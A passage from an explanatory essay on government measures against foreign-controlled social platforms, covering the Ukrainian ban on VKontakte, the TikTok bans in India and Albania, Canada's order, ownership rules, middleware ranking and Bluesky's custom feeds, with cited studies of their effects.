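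*Fighting Propaganda with Censorship* (Golovchenko 2022) used Crimea as a comparison because Ukraine could not enforce its ban on VKontakte there. Golovchenko counted posts by users in Crimea and by users on the mainland within 50 kilometres of it. Activity in the two groups had followed similar trends before the ban, and few people had expected the ban, so a sudden difference between them afterwards was probably its effect.

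Golovchenko reported on The Journal of Politics blog (2021) that at least 90% of the mainland users were still logging on a month later, but they posted much less. Pro-Russian users cut back as much as pro-Ukrainian ones. He concluded that convenience mattered more than politics, because the few seconds a VPN added to each login were enough to put people off. He expects a ban to work if it really slows people down, if they have a similar site to move to, and if the public already knows the blocked service. Otherwise, a ban might just draw attention to the service.

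Other counts suggest that more people left. DFRLab's *VK Vanishing in Ukraine?* cited an estimate that VKontakte lost 3.7 million Ukrainian users in two weeks while Facebook gained 2.2 million. The estimate may not contradict Golovchenko's figure, because a counter that locates visitors by their internet connection can record a Ukrainian using a VPN as a foreign visitor.

Dek, Kononova and Marchenko's *The Effects of Banning the Social Network VK in Ukraine* followed the network for a year after the ban. Posts in their data fell from 101,000 a day to 38,000 and later to about 28,000, according to Euromaidan Press' *Two important results of Ukraine's ban of VKontakte Russian social network* (2019). About two thirds of ordinary personal accounts became inactive, but only 39 of the 467 accounts that posted about ideology did. Several clusters of pro-Ukrainian posts shrank or vanished, and pro-Russian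 posts made up a larger share of the total.

That looks like a backfire, but the overall drop in posting was much larger than the change in the mix. Ideological posts became 1.22 times as common in the sample, while total posting fell to about 28% of its old level:

0.28 × 1.22 ≈ 0.34

VKontakte therefore carried roughly a third as many ideological posts as before. Pro-Russian posts would have fallen proportionally less, and the people still reading them had fewer opponents to argue with.

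All of these figures measure reach. In a master's thesis on the ban, Zenin considered its effect on people's minds "nearly impossible to measure" with numbers and interviewed experts instead. The war was also changing Ukrainians' opinions of Russia, and the people who left VKontakte may already have distrusted Russia. The ban also restricted free expression, and Zenin cites a 2017 legal analysis that found the ban neither necessary nor proportionate.

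### India's ban on TikTok

India removed TikTok more thoroughly. In June 2020, after a deadly border clash between Indian and Chinese soldiers, the government restricted TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps. It made the block permanent the following January, S&P Global reported. TikTok had around 200 million users in India at the time.

Many of them moved to American platforms that copied the format. Instagram was testing its short-video feature, Reels, in India by July. In the first year after the ban, Indians posted about 6 million Reels a day, compared with 2.5 million videos on the Indian app Moj, according to The Star's *India’s influencers still struggle years after TikTok ban* (2024). Most of the Indian alternatives eventually folded, TIME reported, and India became the biggest market for both Instagram and YouTube. Some early figures probably exaggerate the ban's effect, because Covid-19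 restrictions were also keeping Indians at home. Deccan Herald, for example, reported a 25% rise in the time people spent on YouTube.

ISAS, a South Asian research institute at the National University of Singapore, found that creators in villages and small towns could not rebuild their audiences elsewhere after India's ban. Their viewers lost access to them, so the ban unintentionally changed which Indians other Indians heard from.

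The ban largely removed ByteDance's power to steer what Indians watch. It also gave more of that power to Google and Meta, which is an improvement only for a country that trusts the United States more than China. The figures on users and videos don't show whether Indian opinion changed. A survey of views on China before and after June 2020 would mostly reflect anger about the border clash that month.

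### Albania's ban and Canada's order

Albania's government gave child safety as its reason for banning TikTok. In November 2024 a pupil in Tirana stabbed a 14-year-old boy to death after the two reportedly clashed online, though TikTok said the clash had not started on its platform. The government blocked the app in March 2025, about two months before a parliamentary election. Opposition parties accused the government of trying to silence them, but it denied any connection with the election.

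One VPN company recorded a 1,200% rise in Albanian use within days of the TikTok ban (Kryeziu, *TikTok in Albania, ban ends*, 2026). The government later acknowledged that a full ban had proved "impossible" (Reuters, *TikTok returns to Albania after government-imposed ban*, 2026). Brenton Benja, a technology specialist who tracked the ban, said that all 1.7 million Albanian users had carried on. Candidates from the ruling party used TikTok during the election campaign. Even if every user did carry on, they may have watched much less, as VKontakte's users posted less after Ukraine banned it. It is hard to know, because the government published no assessment.

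The government repealed the ban on 3 February 2026, two days before a hearing at the Constitutional Court. The court still ruled on 11 March that the ban had been unconstitutional and had violated freedom of speech, in part because the government had not sufficiently examined its consequences (Reuters, 2026). The decision may deter the next government from imposing a similar ban, but it came ten months too late to help anyone who wanted to campaign on TikTok in 2025.

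In November 2024, after a national security review, Canada ordered TikTok to close its Canadian business, which handled marketing, advertising and work with creators. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* says the order did not block the app. The order would not have affected the feed, because ByteDance could have kept ranking videos for Canadians from abroad. It would also have removed the local staff and offices through which a Canadian regulator can most easily put pressure on the company.

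On 21 January 2026 the Federal Court set the order aside with the agreement of both sides, according to Cassels' *More Time on the Clock for TikTok* (2026). The government itself had asked the court to do so (Geist, 2026). After a new review, the government let the business stay in return for binding promises. *Minister Joly’s statement on the outcome of the further national security review* (Government of Canada, 2026) says that TikTok must control access to Canadians' data through security gateways, accept an independent monitor of that access, and protect minors better. Canada has therefore adopted something close to Project Clover, with the same main gap, because none of the announced promises concerns political bias in the recommender.

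### Ownership rules for every platform

A government that blocks one app has to start again when the next one becomes popular. A general rule would define unacceptable owners in advance. Broadcasting law has worked this way for a century. In the United States, foreigners can own at most 20% of a company that holds a broadcasting licence, and at most 25% of its parent unless the Federal Communications Commission allows more.

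A limit on foreign ownership of broadcasters is fairly easy to enforce because a station needs a licence before it can broadcast. Apps don't need one, so an app may have 50 million users before an official asks who owns it. A similar rule for apps would have to require platforms to register their owners once they reached a certain size, or give officials the power to investigate afterwards.

The RESTRICT Act, a bill that a group of American senators led by Mark Warner and John Thune introduced in March 2023, took the second approach. It would have worked in stages:

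1. The Commerce Secretary identifies a technology product with more than a million American users in which a company tied to a foreign adversary has an interest.
2. Officials assess the risk, including the risk of interference in elections.
3. The Secretary can impose conditions on the product or prohibit dealings with it, and the President can force the foreign owner to sell its stake.

The bill named six adversaries: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. The sponsors wanted a new law partly because courts had blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok in 2020. The emergency law he had relied on does not let a President restrict the exchange of information materials such as films and photographs.

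Supporters argued that a general law was fairer than singling out one company, and that it would let officials choose a milder measure than a ban. Critics thought the bill gave the executive branch too much power and the courts too little. It covered many kinds of technology, and its maximum penalty was 20 years in prison. Some feared officials could use it against people who reached a banned app through a VPN, though the sponsors denied intending this. The bill never became law, and Congress passed PAFACA instead.

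### Where to set the limit

A limit on shareholdings is only as good as the method for counting them. Suppose a state fund owns 51% of a holding company, which owns 30% of a platform. Multiplying the stakes gives:

0.51 × 0.30 = 15.3%

That is below a 20% limit. But the fund controls the holding company and can cast all of its votes, so the fund's real voting power is 30%. A rule that only multiplied stakes would understate that power, and a state could lower the calculated share further by adding more companies to the chain.

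Even a perfect count of foreign-owned shares would miss control that doesn't depend on shares, such as Beijing's power over ByteDance's engineers in China. A better test might be whether people under a hostile state's power can change the ranking. This test would cover a platform that licensed its recommender from a hostile country, but not a passive investor. It could also cover American companies with engineers in China, which is logical but would make the law much harder to pass.

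Deciding who counts as hostile is more political. A fixed list is predictable, but it goes out of date and offends the governments on it. A definition based on conduct, such as a record of covert interference in elections, is more flexible but leaves more to the judgement of whoever is in office. Countries would also draw up different lists. 24 Orë's *Gjermania dhe Austria kërkojnë kalimin e TikTok-ut nën pronësi evropiane* reported in November 2026 that Germany and Austria wanted TikTok's business under European ownership and control. A general European ownership requirement, unlike one aimed at hostile states, would also apply to Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X.

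### Retaliation and misuse

Britain's enforcement of its broadcasting law led to a small example of retaliation. In February 2021 the British regulator, Ofcom, withdrew the licence of CGTN, a Chinese state news channel. The licence holder did not control the channel's output, and Ofcom refused to transfer the licence to a company that did, because the Chinese Communist Party ultimately controlled that company. About a week later, China barred BBC World News. Within weeks of that, CGTN could broadcast in Europe again under French jurisdiction, so Britain had applied its rule as written but only briefly inconvenienced the channel.

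China already blocks Facebook, YouTube and X, so it can't retaliate by closing them. It could instead penalize companies that sell cars or phones there. Those companies would probably lobby against any ownership rule, and a small country that trades heavily with China may not dare to apply one.

Governments are more likely to misuse these powers at home where courts are weak. Albania's ban may have been an honest response to a boy's death, but a government that wanted to silence its opponents before an election could have done the same. An ownership rule would give such a government a more respectable excuse, since it could point to a minor foreign investor in any platform it disliked. Requiring published evidence and a court hearing before a measure takes effect would make misuse harder. The Albanian case shows that a quick hearing matters more than a sympathetic court. But the delay would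 also help a foreign state that really was using the platform to influence a vote the following week.

### Letting users choose who ranks

Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford University proposed in 2020 that independent companies should be able to supply the ranking on large platforms. They called such a service "middleware" because it would sit between the platform and the user. A user of a video app would pick a service, perhaps from a newspaper, a university or a church. The platform would send the service a list of candidate videos, the service would put them in order, and the app would display the result.

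This would end the owner's control over the ranking score for everyone who switched. The regulator would also not have to define a fair feed. The browser extensions in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge were a simple form of middleware, so the idea is technically possible, at least on desktop computers. The DSA's option of a feed without profiling is much more limited, because the platform itself builds that feed.

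The owner would keep control of the pool of candidates. If videos on an issue are evenly split and the owner secretly removes half of those on one side, that side's share of the pool falls to:

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.50) ≈ 33%

An outside service that treated both sides equally would still pass this tilt on to its users, who might trust the results more because the ranking was independent. The service could detect the tilt only if it had a complete list of what people had uploaded.

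The owner would also decide what data to supply. Without records of how long people watch each video, a ranking service would probably produce a duller feed. But Daphne Keller, a legal scholar at Stanford who supports middleware, has warned that a good ranking may need data about a user's friends, who never agreed to share it. A hostile state could also set up an attractive ranking service and gain both the data and the power to steer what users see, without owning a platform. Regulators would therefore have to vet the services, which would raise many of the same questions as ownership does.

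Finally, most people keep the default. Only about a quarter of the participants in the trial of X's recommender had been using the chronological feed beforehand. In the earlier example, a steered feed moved national opinion by 0.6 percentage points. If 10% of the platform's users switched to an outside service that was free of bias, the shift would be:

0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 points

The actual reduction might be even smaller, since the people who switch are likely to be those already suspicious of the feed. A regulator could strengthen the measure by making new users choose a ranking service when they sign up. Ranking services would also need income from subscriptions, public funding or a share of the platform's advertising revenue, though relying on advertising revenue would leave them dependent on the platform's owner.

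### Bluesky's custom feeds

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, has let anyone build a feed since 2023. It publishes a continuous stream of all public posts. A developer's program reads the stream and selects posts by any rule the developer chooses, such as including only photographs of birds or the most popular posts from scientists. When a user opens that feed, Bluesky gets a list of posts from the program, fetches their text and pictures, and displays them in the order given. Users can save several feeds and switch between them.

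People had built tens of thousands of custom feeds on Bluesky by 2024. This shows that outsiders will supply rankings if a platform makes it easy, though many of the feeds are hobby projects with few readers. The number of feeds also doesn't show how much of their time people spend on them rather than on Bluesky's own feeds.

Bluesky still controls its own app, so it chooses what new users see first and can hide a post that a custom feed has selected. But because the stream of posts is public, an outsider can compare it with what the app displays and notice if a subject is missing. This openness protects against a hostile owner more than the choice of feeds does, and it would be the hardest part to impose on TikTok. Bluesky's designers built the network to be open, and its posts are mostly short public texts. A hostile owner would have to open its full pool of videos under legal pressure,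 and a regulator would have to check that the pool was complete.

### Rules for every platform

A state can influence a platform's users without owning the platform. Russia used fake accounts on American platforms in 2016, and the 2024 campaign in Romania manipulated TikTok from outside, whoever paid for it. In November 2026 TikTok said it had removed accounts from a network that used deepfakes (realistic AI-made videos) to spread false and divisive claims to Canadians (CTV News' *TikTok says it has taken down deepfake videos spreading trade falsehoods* (2026)). Supporters of general rules argue that a change of owner would do nothing about such networks, whereas duties to find fake accounts, label advertisements and open data to researchers would help on every platform. Albania now seems to be moving towards general rules. SkyWeb's *LIGJI I RI/ Facebook, TikTok dhe të tjerë do të kenë përgjegjësi*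 (2026) reports that a draft law would give foreign platforms direct legal duties there, wherever they have their headquarters.

There is some evidence that a rule covering many platforms can reduce a state's reach. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik from television and online platforms. *Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent, 2026) studied 146,633 Twitter users in seven European countries, some of them outside the EU. After the ban, pro-Russian posts by EU users fell by 13.6% relative to those by users outside the EU. Almost all of the fall was in posts that didn't mention RT or Sputnik, which suggests that the outlets had been supplying other people with stories and arguments.

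The study covers only the two weeks after the ban, and other events could have changed Europeans' posts about Russia then. The researchers found a larger fall among users more closely connected to the banned outlets, which makes the ban a more likely cause. But people's posts may not match their beliefs. The researchers also told half of 900 survey participants about the ban. That half rated the EU's commitment to free speech and independent media slightly lower than the other half did, by 0.09 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

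YouTube's own worldwide ban on Russian state media, which began about ten days after the EU's, had a more mixed result. In *Information control on YouTube during Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, Golovchenko, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) counted comments on Russian-language channels. Daily comments on the banned channels fell from 12,517 to 23, while comments on other pro-Kremlin channels rose from 1,199 to 2,513. That increase equals only about a tenth of the comments the banned channels lost, and some of it may have come from the war, because the 1,199 figure dates from before the invasion. However, a tenth could underestimate how much activity survived elsewhere, because people may have moved to channels outside the sample or to other sites.

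Defenders of ownership rules reply that all this concerns states working from outside, and that general rules leave a hostile owner's power intact. ByteDance could ban RT, label every advertisement and delete thousands of fake accounts, and still rank videos about Taiwan lower. It could also remove the networks that work for other governments and overlook those that work for Beijing. Canadians know about the deepfake network because TikTok announced its removal, and a company taking orders from its government would not announce that it had removed that government's network.

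General rules could still help expose such selective enforcement. If every large platform had to report the covert networks it found, and Meta and Google kept finding Chinese operations while TikTok found none, a regulator would have a reason to investigate. The comparison would not reveal bias in the ranking, because a hostile owner can make a subject less visible without using fake accounts.
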